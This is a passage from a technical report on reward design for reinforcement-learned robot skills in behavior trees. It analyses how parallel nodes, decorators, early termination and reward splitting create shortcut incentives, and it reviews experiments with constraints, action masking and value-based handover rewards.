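which is at least f whenever c is at least (1 − γ) × f. For f = 1 and γ = 0.99, the cost per step has to be at least 0.01. Schmeil and colleagues use a step cost for a similar reason, to discourage policies that do nothing in order to avoid penalties. Over the longest possible episode it adds up to 0.9, where the reward for the whole task is 1.

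Some trees replace the fixed order of a fallback with a learned choice among the children. Pereira and Engel give the example of an agent in a life simulation that can find food, eat, rest, hide or run from predators. If the node's reward came from its children's status, and resting succeeded after one tick while finding food took 50, resting would earn 50 times as much reward per tick. The reward they propose for this example combines variables such as hunger, fatigue and health. It avoids the problem because it measures the agent's condition, which the choices are meant to improve.

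### Parallel nodes

A parallel node ticks all its children at once. In the version Colledanchise and Ögren describe, a node with N children returns success when at least M of them succeed, failure when at least N − M + 1 fail, and running otherwise. A designer may set M below N so that one faulty part does not stop the whole task.

Suppose a delivery has three parts: placing the item (40 steps), scanning its label (10 steps) and closing the shelf's gate (15 steps). The scanner sometimes breaks, so the designer sets M to 2. One policy controls all three parts. It receives a reward of 1 when the node succeeds and loses 0.01 per step. Assume each part always works.

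| Parts completed | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Label and gate | 25 | 0.75 |
| Item and label | 50 | 0.50 |
| Item and gate | 55 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring policy scans labels and closes gates but never places an item. The designer set the threshold to allow for an occasional fault, but the policy can use it to skip placement every time, which is the step that takes the most effort.

One solution is to reward each part separately, by more than its cost, for example 0.6 for the item and 0.2 each for the label and the gate. Completing all three then gives a net reward of 0.35, more than completing any two. This works only if the training episode continues after two parts have succeeded. In the finished tree, Item Placed should also be a separate condition in a sequence with the parallel node, so that the sequence cannot succeed without it, whatever the parallel node's threshold. A threshold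 below N is safer when the parts are interchangeable, such as three equally good shelves.

Pereira and Engel give the parallel node separate thresholds for success and failure, which can leave it stuck. With four children and both thresholds at 3, two successes and two failures reach neither threshold, so the node returns running indefinitely. A policy that loses less reward by waiting than by failing could learn to keep the node in this state. With N children, thresholds of M for success and N − M + 1 for failure prevent this. They add up to N + 1, so exactly one is met once every child has succeeded or failed.

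Parallel nodes also differ in whether M children have to return success on the same tick. The plain version requires this, but the Petri net of Schmeil and colleagues collects a token for each child that succeeds and keeps the tokens until there are M. For a child such as "eventually at the target", the policy could place the item, collect the token and then knock the item off the shelf while closing the gate. Rechecking every condition before giving the final reward would catch this.

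### Decorators

A decorator is a node that has one child and changes that child's status or limits how often it runs. An invert decorator swaps success and failure, and a force-success decorator turns failure into success, which is useful for optional steps such as scanning a label that may be missing. But if the reward depends on the decorator's status, a skill under force-success can fail on its first step and still earn 0.99. The reward should come from the condition that the skill is meant to make true, before any decorator changes the result.

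A time limit can make a shortcut the only method that works. The max-T-sec decorator that Colledanchise and Ögren describe returns failure if its child is still running after T seconds. Suppose the limit corresponds to 30 steps and the item has to stay on the target. Careful placement never finishes in time and gets a total reward of −0.30, while the toss gets 0.12. A penalty for hard landings might stop the toss, but it wouldn't help the robot deliver anything. The designer can instead train the skill without the limit, with a small penalty for each step, and then set the limit above the time careful placement takes.

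The max-N-tries decorator lets its child fail N times and after that returns failure without ticking it. Suppose Place receives a reward of 1 if the item stays, and pickups between tries carry no penalty. If the policy has to use the same method on every try, tossing becomes better than careful placement once N reaches 16. If the policy can see how many tries are left, this happens at N = 3. The best policy then tosses the item on the first try and places it carefully on the other two, for a return of 0.582, compared with 0.579 for careful placement on all three. The gain is small, but the policy tosses the item in every delivery. If each pickup carries the penalty for one step, careful placement is the best choice on every try, whatever N is.

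### Rewards that depend on how the designer groups the nodes

A tree can also affect incentives by dividing up a reward. Schmeil and colleagues start with a reward for the whole task and pass it down from the root to the leaves. They point out that grouping the same leaves differently changes what each leaf receives. The rewards can therefore change even when the regrouping makes no difference to how a robot behaves, as with nested plain sequences. Kartašev and colleagues treat a sequence inside a sequence as equivalent to one long sequence.

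Suppose the whole delivery earns a reward of 1 and each sequence divides its share equally among its children. The item has to stay on the target, Place gets one attempt, and each step reduces the reward by 0.01.

| Grouping | Reward for Place | Careful placement | Toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Grasp, Move), Place | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Grasp, Move, Place | 1/3 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Grasp, (Move, Place) | 1/4 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

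Careful placement beats the toss only if the reward for Place is above about 0.43. Two of these three groupings therefore favor the toss, although all three trees run the same skills in the same order. The remedy is to set each leaf's reward by hand, high enough to make doing the job properly worthwhile, instead of letting it depend on the layout. Schmeil and colleagues tried giving later leaves larger rewards, which led to slightly faster learning than an even split in the hardest mazes. This would also help Place, which comes last.

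In their example for fallbacks, every child receives the full reward, because any one of them can complete the node. In a maze where the goal was behind one of several locked doors, the agent earned a reward for each door it opened until it found the goal. This suits a search, but suppose a fallback contains two equally good ways of delivering an item, each with two steps worth 0.5. A policy that completes the first step of both before finishing one earns 1.5 instead of 1. Rewarding progress only when it exceeds the best progress so far on any branch would remove the extra 0.5.

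The path of the ticks can also delay a penalty. Potteiger and colleagues update only the leaves that a tick reaches, and the others keep their old status. In their task with a key and a locked door, the subtree for the key comes first. If the agent opens the door and then drops the key, the ticks stop at that subtree. If the agent then shuts the door, it receives no penalty for shutting it until it has picked up the key again, and none at all if it reopens the door before then. To penalize every loss immediately, a designer has to check all the conditions at every step, including those that the ticks do not reach.

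### Skills trained alone

A skill can learn to exploit a node only if the node affects its training. If Place trains by itself, with a reward for meeting its own condition and no retries, repairs or alternatives in its episodes, it can't learn to rely on any of them. Once training has stopped, a designer can put a retry decorator above Place without making it less careful.

A skill trained outside the tree may still have habits that cause trouble in it. Rietz and colleagues trained each warehouse skill in a separate environment. Move received a reward for getting closer to its destination and penalties for collisions and time, so it could not have learned that Grasp would pick up a dropped box. Yet when they combined the skills trained without progress constraints, the robot lost Have Item in about 55% of 1,000 test episodes, and Move's habit of dropping the box made the tree switch back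 and forth between skills. Move probably dropped the box because its reward did not depend on whether it held the box. Counting repair steps differently would not have helped, because Move's training included no repairs.

Kartašev and colleagues' training method falls between these cases when a broken ACC ends the episode, because the other skills then affect where the skill starts but not its return. If a designer keeps training the skill in the finished tree and rewards it when a node above it succeeds, the skill can start to gain reward through the other branches, even if it was careful when trained alone.

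## Keeping a skill from undoing earlier steps

When a skill is rewarded only for its own postcondition, nothing in training discourages it from undoing what other skills have achieved. For example, rewarding Chase cow only for Close to cow favors the shortest route, even through a fire, which can start the loop with Escape from fire described earlier.

Researchers have measured this fault in behavior trees. Kartašev and colleagues tried to prevent it by changing the reward and how the episode ends, while Rietz and colleagues tried removing the actions that cause it. Both experiments ran in simulation.

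### How a loop starts and how it ends

A trained skill chooses its actions from the current state alone. If Escape from fire always returns the agent to the spot from which Chase cow walked into the fire, and nothing else has changed, Chase cow will walk into the fire again, and the two skills will alternate forever. In practice, the cow usually moves or the escape ends in a slightly different place, so a later attempt may get past the fire.

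A theorem by Ögren and Sprague gives conditions under which a tree can't loop. The designer numbers the skills in the order they should run, which in the warehouse is Move (to the item), Grasp, Move (to the goal) and Place. Each skill must give up control within a time limit τ, and control may then pass only to a skill with a higher number, unless the whole task is complete. A tree with N skills then succeeds within time Nτ. For example, if each warehouse skill needed at most 300 steps, a delivery would take at most 1,200.

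Skills that only occasionally undo earlier steps do limited harm. If every change of skill goes forward with probability at least p, the expected number of changes before success is at most N/pᴺ, where N is the number of skills. For four skills, the bound is about 6 when p = 0.9 and 64 when p = 0.5. If a skill walks into the fire every time, p is zero and the bound sets no limit.

Sprague and Ögren later extended the theory to trees whose skills switch in a cycle. Success is still guaranteed if the system leaves every cycle within a bounded time, as when a robot lawnmower keeps returning to its charger but eventually finishes the lawn. However, the designer has to know that the cycle will end, which is often uncertain with a learned skill.

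### The Minecraft experiment

Kartašev and colleagues trained two skills from their Minecraft tree, Defeat hostile and Chase cow. Defeat hostile has one ACC, Safe from fire, while Chase cow has three. They trained each skill for 2 million steps under each of the four reward settings described earlier: ignoring the ACCs, giving a penalty of 10 for each step that violates an ACC, ending the episode on a violation, and ending it with a penalty of 1,000.

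They then ran the whole tree for 1,000 episodes per setting in two scenarios. In the hostile scenario, the agent starts near a hostile and isn't hungry, so it only has to win the fight and stay out of the fire. In the hungry scenario, it starts at a safe distance from fire and hostiles and has to reach a cow. The step counts in the tables are averages over all episodes.

Hostile scenario:

| Setting | Episodes with a violation | Steps in violation | Steps to finish |
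|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.8% | 2.1 | 446 |
| Charge only | 5.6% | 0.4 | 422 |
| End only | 3.4% | 0.24 | 437 |
| Charge and end | 2.9% | 0.15 | 460 |

Hungry scenario:

| Setting | Episodes with a violation | Steps in violation | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790 | 952 |
| Charge only | 18.6% | 134 | 303 |
| End only | 1.1% | 6.7 | 184 |
| Charge and end | 0% | 0 | 176 |

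Almost the entire gain in the hungry scenario comes from time spent in violation. Subtracting those steps from the completion times leaves 162, 169, 177 and 176 steps, so the agents needed about equally long for everything else. Dividing the steps in violation by the share of episodes that had one gives 790, 720 and 609 steps per affected episode for the first three settings. Accounting for the ACCs therefore made violations much rarer but not much shorter. (The figure of 609 rests on only 11 episodes.)

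In the hostile scenario, the same division gives 5 to 10 steps per affected episode, so there was little time to save. In fact, the setting with the fewest violations was the slowest. Kartašev and colleagues don't mention repeating the training runs, and differences of this size could come from luck in training.

The paper is inconsistent about which condition the agents violated in the hungry scenario. It is "Safe from fire" in the table's footnote but "Safe from hostiles" in the text, which describes a long fight after the agent comes too close. The text is more plausible, because these violations lasted hundreds of steps, while the fire violations in the other scenario lasted only a few. If the text is right, the results don't show how often the hungry agents walked into fire.

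All of the agents eventually defeated the hostile, so none got stuck permanently. The experiment therefore measures how much a long repair hurts performance, but it doesn't reproduce the endless loop between the fire and the cow that motivated the experiment.

### What the charge buys

The calculations from here through the discussion of early exits are not from the papers, and they omit discounting unless otherwise noted.

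In the charge-only setting, the penalty is 10 for a violating step and 0.1 for an ordinary one. The agent therefore does better by walking through the fire only if going around adds more than 100 steps for each step in the flames. A fire three steps wide would justify a detour of up to 300 extra steps, which is more than the agent needs for the whole hungry scenario.

Whether the penalty keeps the skill out of the fire depends on the discount factor, a setting unrelated to fire. The penalty looks large enough on these numbers, but with a discount factor of 0.99, stepping into the fire to save two steps can be worthwhile when the cow is near, as calculated earlier.

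The charge-only setting has another weakness, which may explain why 18.6% of its hungry episodes still had a violation. If Chase cow keeps control after a violation during training, it can run past the hostile to the cow. Twenty steps too close to the hostile would subtract 200 from the reward, while reaching the cow adds 1,000. In the finished tree, Defeat hostile takes over at the first of those 20 steps and the long fight begins. Ending the training episode at the violation removes this mismatch between training and the finished tree.

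### When leaving early pays

As calculated earlier, ending the episode without a charge can make leaving early the best policy when success is certain but far away. If success is uncertain, this can happen much sooner. Suppose that n steps remain, that the chance of success is p, and that the policy uses all n steps either way. Carrying on is then worth

1000p − 0.1n,

while breaking an ACC ends the episode and brings nothing further. Leaving early is better whenever p is below 0.0001n. With 1,000 steps left, that means a chance of success below 10%.

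*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), which learns reward functions as decision trees, gives the general rule that negative rewards before the end of an episode encourage a policy to end it, and positive rewards encourage it to keep going. The paper uses negative rewards for a landing task because those episodes usually end with a successful landing. Episodes of Chase cow can end at the cow or in the fire, and the negative reward for each step makes both endings more attractive.

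Kartašev and colleagues call ending an episode because of a violation "always a negative occurrence". This is true only while continuing has a higher expected return than ending, which here requires p to be above 0.0001n. A trained policy easily meets this condition. The hungry agent needs about 176 steps, so the threshold is below 2%. There is also no sign that agents sought an early exit, since only 1.1% and 3.4% of the end-only episodes had a violation.

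The risk is greater early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the cow. Discounting doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, success would take 200 steps, and failed attempts run until a distant time limit. Leaving is then better if the chance of success is below about 7%. A policy that discovers this exit early could stop looking for the cow, and the skill would look to the designer as if it couldn't learn.

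A large enough penalty on termination removes the incentive to end an episode early. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proves that ending episodes at a violation leads to the best policy that respects the constraint, provided the reward for ending is sufficiently low. In the Minecraft setting, the termination penalty must exceed the total penalty for all remaining steps. A termination penalty above 100 is enough for 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, one above 10 is enough for any number of steps, so the penalty of 1,000 that Kartašev and colleagues used is much larger than necessary.

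Even with that penalty, a skill can earn more reward by risking a violation. A violation forfeits the success reward of 1,000 and adds a penalty of 1,000, which together equal the time penalty for 20,000 steps. If one route carries a 1% risk of a violation and another carries none, the risky route is still better when it saves more than 200 steps. In the end-only setting, it only has to save more than 100.

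*CaT* (2024) applies a softer version of the same idea to legged robots, without behavior trees. It cuts off future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation, while the simulation continues, as in the Minecraft training. The paper argues against ending the episode at every violation because the robot then learns nothing about how to recover. This matters less in a behavior tree, where another skill handles recovery, but exploration is still a concern because a skill whose episodes keep ending near the fire gets little practice on the far side of it.

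*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses this method for a four-legged robot with an arm and is frank about its limits. The probability of cutting off the reward is

δ = the largest, over all constraints, of p_max × (size of the violation / largest recent violation),

where p_max is a cap that the designer sets for each constraint. With a cap below 1, the best policy will generally accept some violations in return for more task reward. Only a cap of 1 makes a violation certain to end the reward.

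Under this rule, the penalty for a violation depends on how much reward lies ahead. If δ is 0.1 and the future reward is worth 500, a violating step loses about 50. If the future reward is worth −5 because of time penalties, the same step gains about 0.5, so there is still a weaker incentive to leave early.

### Which states a skill may enter

All of these settings penalize violations, but a policy will still commit one when the reward outweighs the penalty. Rietz and colleagues instead remove the actions that cause violations from the skill's choices, regardless of their reward. This requires first knowing which states each skill is allowed to enter.

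The convergence theorem uses a convergence set C(i) for each skill i, which contains the skill's own operating region, the operating regions of all later skills, and the success region of the whole tree. (One formula in the paper omits the skill's own region, but the worked example includes it.) A skill that keeps the state inside this set can't send the tree back to an earlier stage.

For the warehouse, the operating regions worked out earlier combine into short conditions:

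| Skill | What has to stay true |
|---|---|
| Move (to the item) | Safe |
| Grasp | Safe, and at least one of Near Item, Have Item and Item Placed |
| Move (to the goal) | Safe, and at least one of Have Item and Item Placed |
| Place | Safe, and either Item Placed or both Have Item and At Goal |

The requirements grow toward the end of the task because there is more progress to lose. They also cover more than the ACCs do. The only ACC of Place is Safe, so the ACC method would not penalize Place for dropping the item short of the target. A progress constraint based on the convergence set prevents this. Such a constraint also applies to trees not built by backward chaining, as long as the designer can state the intended order.

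The constraint can conflict with a stricter success condition. In the warehouse simulation, it removed every action by which Place could release the box, so Item Placed evidently becomes true while the gripper still holds the box. If the designer required the gripper to let go before Item Placed could become true, letting go would make Have Item false while Item Placed was still false. That state is outside the convergence set, so the constraint would make success impossible. The separate Withdraw Arm skill suggested earlier also solves this problem. Its operating region comes after that of Place in the intended order, so releasing the box at the target keeps the state inside the set.

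### Looking more than one step ahead

A convergence set can't be reliably enforced just by forbidding any action whose next state lies outside it, though this is the simplest method. Rietz and colleagues show why by putting a slope beside the unsafe region in their two-dimensional task. On the slope, actions have no effect and the point slides into the unsafe region. Safe remains true all the way down, so a check of only the next state would allow the move onto the slope. By the time the next state is unsafe, no action can prevent it.

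The remedy is to calculate how badly things will go from each state even under the safest possible actions. Give every state x a label l(x), which is positive inside the convergence set and negative outside it. The feasibility V(x) is the lowest label that the system will meet from x onward if it always acts as safely as it can. It satisfies

V(x) = min[ l(x), max V(x′) ],

where the maximum is over the states x′ that the available actions lead to. In an invented version with labels of +1 and −1 and a slope two steps long, the values are:

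| State | Label | Best V one step later | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the unsafe region | −1 | does not matter | −1 |
| On the slope, one step from the unsafe region | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| On the slope, two steps away | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| On flat ground beside the slope | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The danger extends back from the unsafe region to the top of the slope, because no action on the slope can keep the point out of that region. On the flat ground, where the point can still avoid the slope, an action that leads onto the slope scores −1 and one that stays off it scores +1.

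The system has to learn these scores from recorded experience, because nobody gives it the rules of motion. The plain equation doesn't guarantee that repeated updates settle on an answer, so Rietz and colleagues use a discounted version from earlier work on robot safety:

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) × l(x) + γ × min[ l(x), max Q(x′, u′) ],

where u is the action taken in x and the maximum is over the next action u′. A neural network learns to predict Q, and the skill may choose only actions with a predicted Q of at least zero. This restriction is called action masking. The learned policy still picks among the remaining actions by reward.

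Discounting reduces the effect of a distant violation on a state's value. With labels of +1 and −1, a state from which a violation is unavoidable in k steps has a value of 1 − 2γᵏ (derived here from the equation). At γ = 0.99, this value becomes positive once k reaches 69, so the top of a slope that takes 69 steps to slide down would look safe. At γ = 0.9, this happens at seven steps. A designer therefore has to choose γ based on the longest unavoidable slide. In the experiment, the learned function did mark the slope as a place to avoid.

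### The order of training

The skills learn one at a time, in the order in which they should run. For each skill, the procedure is:

1. Take all the transitions recorded so far and label each state by whether it lies in the skill's convergence set. The conditions in the tree supply these labels, so no person has to judge them.
2. Train the network that predicts Q on this data.
3. Train the skill with its actions masked, and record its transitions for the skills that follow.

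Move needs a constraint before any earlier skill has produced data, because it must avoid the forklift from the start. For this constraint, Rietz and colleagues used 5 million transitions from an unconstrained version of Move, compared with 100 million to train the policy itself. Since Move occurs twice in the tree, the program checks which operating region the state is in and applies the matching mask. The robot can use its gripper freely on the way to the item but can't release the item on the way to the goal.

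Masking also speeds up learning by leaving fewer actions to try. Place reached a stable result after about 13 million steps, compared with 22 million without the mask. In the two-dimensional task, the constrained method needed about 100,000 steps, while a method that penalized violations needed about a million. The constrained goal skill never entered the unsafe region, even during training.

The mask's accuracy depends on the recordings used to train it. Rietz and colleagues name insufficient data as a limitation, because they assume that ordinary exploration produces enough examples. If the recordings contain few dropped boxes, the network may not recognize the actions that lead to a drop. It could also wrongly forbid a harmless action, and this error would be hard to discover because the masked skill never tries the action and so never records a harmless outcome.

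### The warehouse results

Rietz and colleagues compared three ways of training the warehouse skills. The unconstrained method uses only each skill's own reward, as in the learning action node of Pereira and Engel. The penalty method also subtracts reward when the skill violates a progress constraint, much as Kartašev and colleagues did for ACCs. The constrained method masks actions throughout training. They also tested the first two methods with masks added after training. Each version ran for 1,000 random episodes in a layout the skills had not been trained in.

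| Method | Success | Out of time | Failure | Steps to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 78% | 3% | 19% | 1,187 |
| Unconstrained, masks added later | 44% | 31% | 25% | 2,782 |
| Penalty | 83% | 1% | 16% | 1,155 |
| Penalty, masks added later | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1,208 |
| Constrained | 93% | 0% | 7% | 1,006 |

The next table gives the number of violations of each condition and, in brackets, the share of episodes with at least one.

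| Method | Have Item | Near Item | At Goal | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1,211 (54.55%) | 0 (0%) | 62 (2.99%) | 400 (37.66%) |
| Unconstrained, masks added later | 2 (0.20%) | 0 (0%) | 99 (1.30%) | 389 (34.37%) |
| Penalty | 155 (13.77%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (0.10%) | 481 (43.46%) |
| Penalty, masks added later | 11 (1.10%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (0.10%) | 296 (27.27%) |
| Constrained | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 198 (19.30%) |

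The constrained method is clearly the best of the five. It beat the penalty method by 10 percentage points, about seven times the standard error for samples of this size (this report's calculation, which ignores chance differences in training). Its completion times were also the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 303 steps compared with 959 for the unconstrained method.

Most of the difference in violations is in Have Item. The unconstrained robot lost its item about 2.2 times per affected episode, compared with about 1.1 times with the penalty. So the penalty made drops rarer and mostly prevented repeated drops within an episode.

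The masks were much less effective for Safe. Even the constrained robot violated it in 19.30% of episodes, and the robot trained with penalties violated it more often than the unconstrained one. This is probably because the forklift moves independently. The theory assumes that the current state and the robot's action determine what happens next, but the robot can't predict where the forklift will turn, and masking the robot's actions can't stop the forklift from driving up to it. Only 7% of the constrained episodes failed and none ran out of time, so at least 12% included a violation of Safe and still ended in a delivery.

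Adding masks after training cut the success rate of the unconstrained skills from 78% to 44%, although these skills almost stopped losing the item. The masks blocked actions that the skills had learned to rely on, perhaps including dropping the item to place it. With masks added, the success rate of the skills trained with a penalty went from 83% to 82%, a difference well within chance. These skills had already learned to hold on to the item, so the masks probably changed fewer of their choices.

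Rietz and colleagues conclude that constraints have to be part of training, and the evidence for this is strong for the unconstrained skills. For the penalized skills, adding masks after training didn't measurably harm the success rate, but it didn't raise it to 93% either. A designer who already has a set of penalized skills could reasonably add masks as a safeguard and retrain only the skills that get worse. The designer may also learn from a large fall like the first one what a skill has come to depend on.

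### Requirements that no node expresses

The convergence sets depend only on the tree's conditions. The mask stops Place from releasing a jar too early, but Place can still set the jar down hard enough to crack it, or knock a neighboring box off the shelf on the way to the target. Have Item, At Goal and Safe all stay true in both cases, so the state never leaves the convergence set and the mask allows the actions. The zeros in the last row of the table therefore don't rule out cracked jars.

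The constraint doesn't make Item Placed any stricter either. Every state in the tree's success region belongs to every convergence set, so a skill may enter that region by any route that avoids a setback. If the check accepts a box that hangs half over the edge of the shelf, the mask also allows that placement.

A designer can extend the protection by adding a condition to the tree. If the designer puts Neighbor On Shelf next to Safe at the start of the root sequence, it becomes part of every operating region, and all four occurrences of the skills then have to preserve it. The network that predicts Q needs recordings in which boxes fall, so the robot has to knock some over in simulation first.

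The new condition also changes what the tree does when a box falls for another reason, such as a bump from the forklift. If the condition is placed directly in the root sequence, the whole tree fails until somebody puts the box back. The designer can avoid this by placing the condition under a fallback with a skill that picks up fallen boxes, but that skill needs its own success condition and reward.

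## Making a skill hand over a usable state

Progress constraints keep a skill from undoing finished steps, but they treat every permitted end state as equally good. Suppose Grasp attaches the suction cup near one corner of a box. Have Item becomes true, Grasp receives its reward, and Move takes over. The box swings and falls off at the first turn. Grasp broke no condition while it was in control, and the fall doesn't reduce its reward.

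*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) uses the term "semantic handoff failure" for cases where a skill satisfies its postcondition but leaves the robot, the objects or the camera view in a state from which the next skill can't succeed. Tests of single skills can miss these failures because they start each skill from a prepared state, whereas in a full task a skill starts from the state the previous one left.

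The designer could add a clause about the grip to Have Item, but would first have to find out which grips hold during the move. Move's value function can show this, since it is lower for grips that tend to fail on the way.

### Best for each skill, or best for the whole task

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for a task that a programmer has divided into subtasks. A recursively optimal policy maximizes each subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy achieves the highest total reward of any policy that fits the division. Training every leaf of a behavior tree on its own postcondition produces, at best, a recursively optimal policy.

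*Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (Kartašev and Ögren, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small example. An agent has to leave one room and reach object A in the next. One skill takes it to the next room, and another takes it from there to A. Two doors connect the rooms. A is 11 steps from the lower door but only 2 from the upper one.

If the agent starts in the lower half of the room, a skill that minimizes its own steps sends it through the lower door. The upper door is better for the whole task whenever reaching it takes fewer than 9 extra steps. For instance, if the lower door is 3 steps away and the upper door 8, the whole trip takes 3 + 11 = 14 steps through the lower door and 8 + 2 = 10 through the upper one. The tree can't detect the waste, because "in the next room" is true at both doors.

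Dietterich has a nearly identical maze, in which every move earns a reward of −1 and the rest of the task is worth −2 from one exit and −6 from the other. If the skill for leaving the room receives these values as its final reward, its best policy is also the best for the whole task. He credits the idea to Dean and Lin, whose 1995 algorithm starts with estimates of the exit values and keeps revising them. That requires solving the whole problem repeatedly, which can take as long as solving it without subtasks. In his own experiments, Dietterich therefore gave every acceptable end state the same reward and every other end state a large fixed penalty. This worked well on his test problems, so a constant reward for success isn't always harmful.

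### The next skill's value as the final reward

Kartašev and Ögren apply the same idea to behavior trees, where the operating regions fix the points at which control passes from one skill to another. Let Ω₁ be the operating region of the earlier skill and Ω₂ that of the later one. Let v₂(s′) be the return that the later skill can expect from state s′. When a step takes the system from Ω₁ into Ω₂, the earlier skill's episode ends and it receives

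r + γ × v₂(s′),

where r is the ordinary reward for that step. In the example with the doors, with a cost of 1 per step and no discounting, this adds −11 at the lower door and −2 at the upper one. The earlier skill's returns are then −14 and −10, and it chooses the upper door.

The proof compares two sets of equations. In the best policy for the whole task, the value of each state satisfies

v(s) = the maximum over actions of the expected value of [ r + γ × v(s′) ].

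For steps that stay inside Ω₁, the earlier skill's own problem has the same terms as the whole task. For steps into Ω₂, an episode that ends at the boundary lacks the term γ × v(s′), and the final reward restores it. The two sets of equations are therefore identical throughout Ω₁, and since they have only one solution, the best policy for the earlier skill is also the best for the whole task. Unlike potential-based shaping, this final reward is meant to change the earlier skill's best policy.

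The result depends on three assumptions about the best policy for the whole task:

- it ends in Ω₂ with a finite total reward;
- it never leaves Ω₂ after entering it;
- from Ω₁ it goes to Ω₂ without passing through any other region.

Without them, v₂ could depend on the earlier skill, which hasn't finished training. For a longer series of skills, the best policy may only move forward through a fixed order of regions, as with Rietz and colleagues' progress constraints. Training then starts with the last skill and works backward.

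Kartašev and Ögren warn that many tasks don't meet these assumptions. The warehouse robot doesn't strictly meet them if the forklift can knock the item out of its gripper, because control then returns to Grasp however well Move behaves. A badly chosen stopping condition can also break the order. In Dietterich's example, a skill for the second room counts as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from most positions, so the robot goes back out and the two skills alternate forever.

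The later skill can be hand-written. In that case, the designer leaves it unchanged and trains only a network that estimates its value from each state. The earlier skill then learns the best behavior possible with that fixed successor.

### The box-pushing experiment

Kartašev and Ögren tested the method in a simulation where a ball has to push a box to a goal area at one edge of a platform. The attempt fails if the ball or the box leaves the platform. The tree has one condition, that the ball is within 2.5 box widths of the box. Push runs while this is true, and Move To runs otherwise. The policies control the ball by applying a force, so the ball keeps its momentum when control passes to Push.

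Push had a learned version and a hand-written one. The hand-written version was deliberately mediocre. It headed for a point on the far side of the box from the goal, then drove straight at the box. Move To's reward fell by 0.001 per step and by 1 for a failure. Its final reward was either 1 for arriving near the box or the pusher's expected discounted value from the state in which Move To arrived. Kartašev and Ögren ran each combination from 10,000 random starting positions, along with a single policy trained on the whole task.

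| Pusher | Final reward for Move To | Success | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 1 for arrival | 39.59% | 238 |
| Hand-written | The pusher's value | 96.69% | 276 |
| Learned | 1 for arrival | 95.20% | 248 |
| Learned | The pusher's value | 99.86% | 204 |
| None (single policy) | Not applicable | 98.76% | 192 |

The hand-written pusher's average reward fell during training even though its code never changed. When Move To was rewarded only for arriving, it learned to arrive as fast as possible, so the pusher had to start with a ball already moving at high speed. These starting states became harder as Move To improved at its own task. Arriving 100 steps sooner increased Move To's total reward by only 0.1 before discounting, but that was enough incentive because Move To was not penalized for speed on arrival.

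Move To received the pusher's value as its final reward, which encouraged it to arrive in a state the pusher could handle. Successful episodes took 38 steps longer on average, and the failure rate fell from about 60% to about 3%.

The learned pusher performed much better after a fast arrival, probably because it trained in the same simulation as Move To and could adapt to the states it received. In this case, the value-based reward made the whole task faster and more reliable.

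Arriving near the box at a useless speed fits the definition of a shortcut, so this is one of the few measured cases of one inside a behavior tree. But the task is simple, with only two skills, and a single policy can solve it. Kartašev and Ögren report variation between episodes but not between training runs, so the gap between 99.86% and 98.76% may be due to luck in training.

### Tightening a nut

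The other experiments in this section did not use behavior trees. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to grasp a wrench, fit it onto a nut with less than 2 mm of clearance, and turn the nut by at least 60°. Their paper, *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*, built each skill from a fixed vision-language-action model and small learned corrections. They trained one set of corrections with a reward of 1 for success. For the other set, they multiplied the Grasp and Insert rewards by the predicted chance that the next skill would succeed.

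To make these predictions, Liu and colleagues collected 2,560 successful end states of the uncorrected skill at each handover. They ran the next skill five times from each state, then trained a network to predict from camera images what share of these runs would succeed. They trained the skills in reverse order, as in the theorem.

The table shows success rates. In the single-skill tests, each skill started from a state that a scripted expert had produced. The fourth column is the product of the three single-skill rates, calculated for this report.

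| Final reward | Grasp | Insert | Turn | All three, if handovers caused no loss | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| Success × predicted success of the next skill | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 87.3% | 85.6% |

Tests of the single skills alone give little reason to prefer the second method. With the constant reward, the robot found grasps that passed the check more reliably but held the wrench at an angle that made it hard to fit onto the nut. The average predicted chance of successful insertion fell from 0.64 before reinforcement learning to 0.32 afterward. With the second reward it was 0.73, but the same network produced both that prediction and the reward, so the full-task success rate is better evidence of the improvement.

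The predictions cover only the next skill, so a grip that makes insertion easy but slips when the wrench turns would earn a high reward. Liu and colleagues note that this shortcut is exact if turning is equally likely to succeed after every successful insertion, and that longer test runs could cover all the remaining skills.

### Changing the next skill, or only the last few movements

A designer can train the next skill to cope with the states in which the previous skill finishes, instead of training the previous skill to finish well. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, did this with a simulated arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it. They ran each trained skill for 500 episodes, saved the full state of the simulation at every success, and started the next skill's training episodes from these states.

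The whole chain succeeded in 85.8% of tests. Each skill did about as well in the chain as it did alone, so the handovers caused few extra failures. A single policy for the whole task averaged 91.4%, although one of its 15 training runs never succeeded in the tests. The chained approach would not help the hand-written pusher, which can't learn, and it does not train the earlier skill to avoid end states from which no successor could recover.

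*SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong et al., 2026) leaves both skills unchanged. Near the end of a skill, the robot samples several short movements from that skill's policy and carries out the one that ends closest to where demonstrations of the next skill began. In 20 trials on each of three tasks with a real robot hand, this raised complete successes from 3 of 60 (5%) to 16 of 60 (27%). The success rates of the separate skills would predict about 30%, so most of the remaining failures came from the skills themselves.

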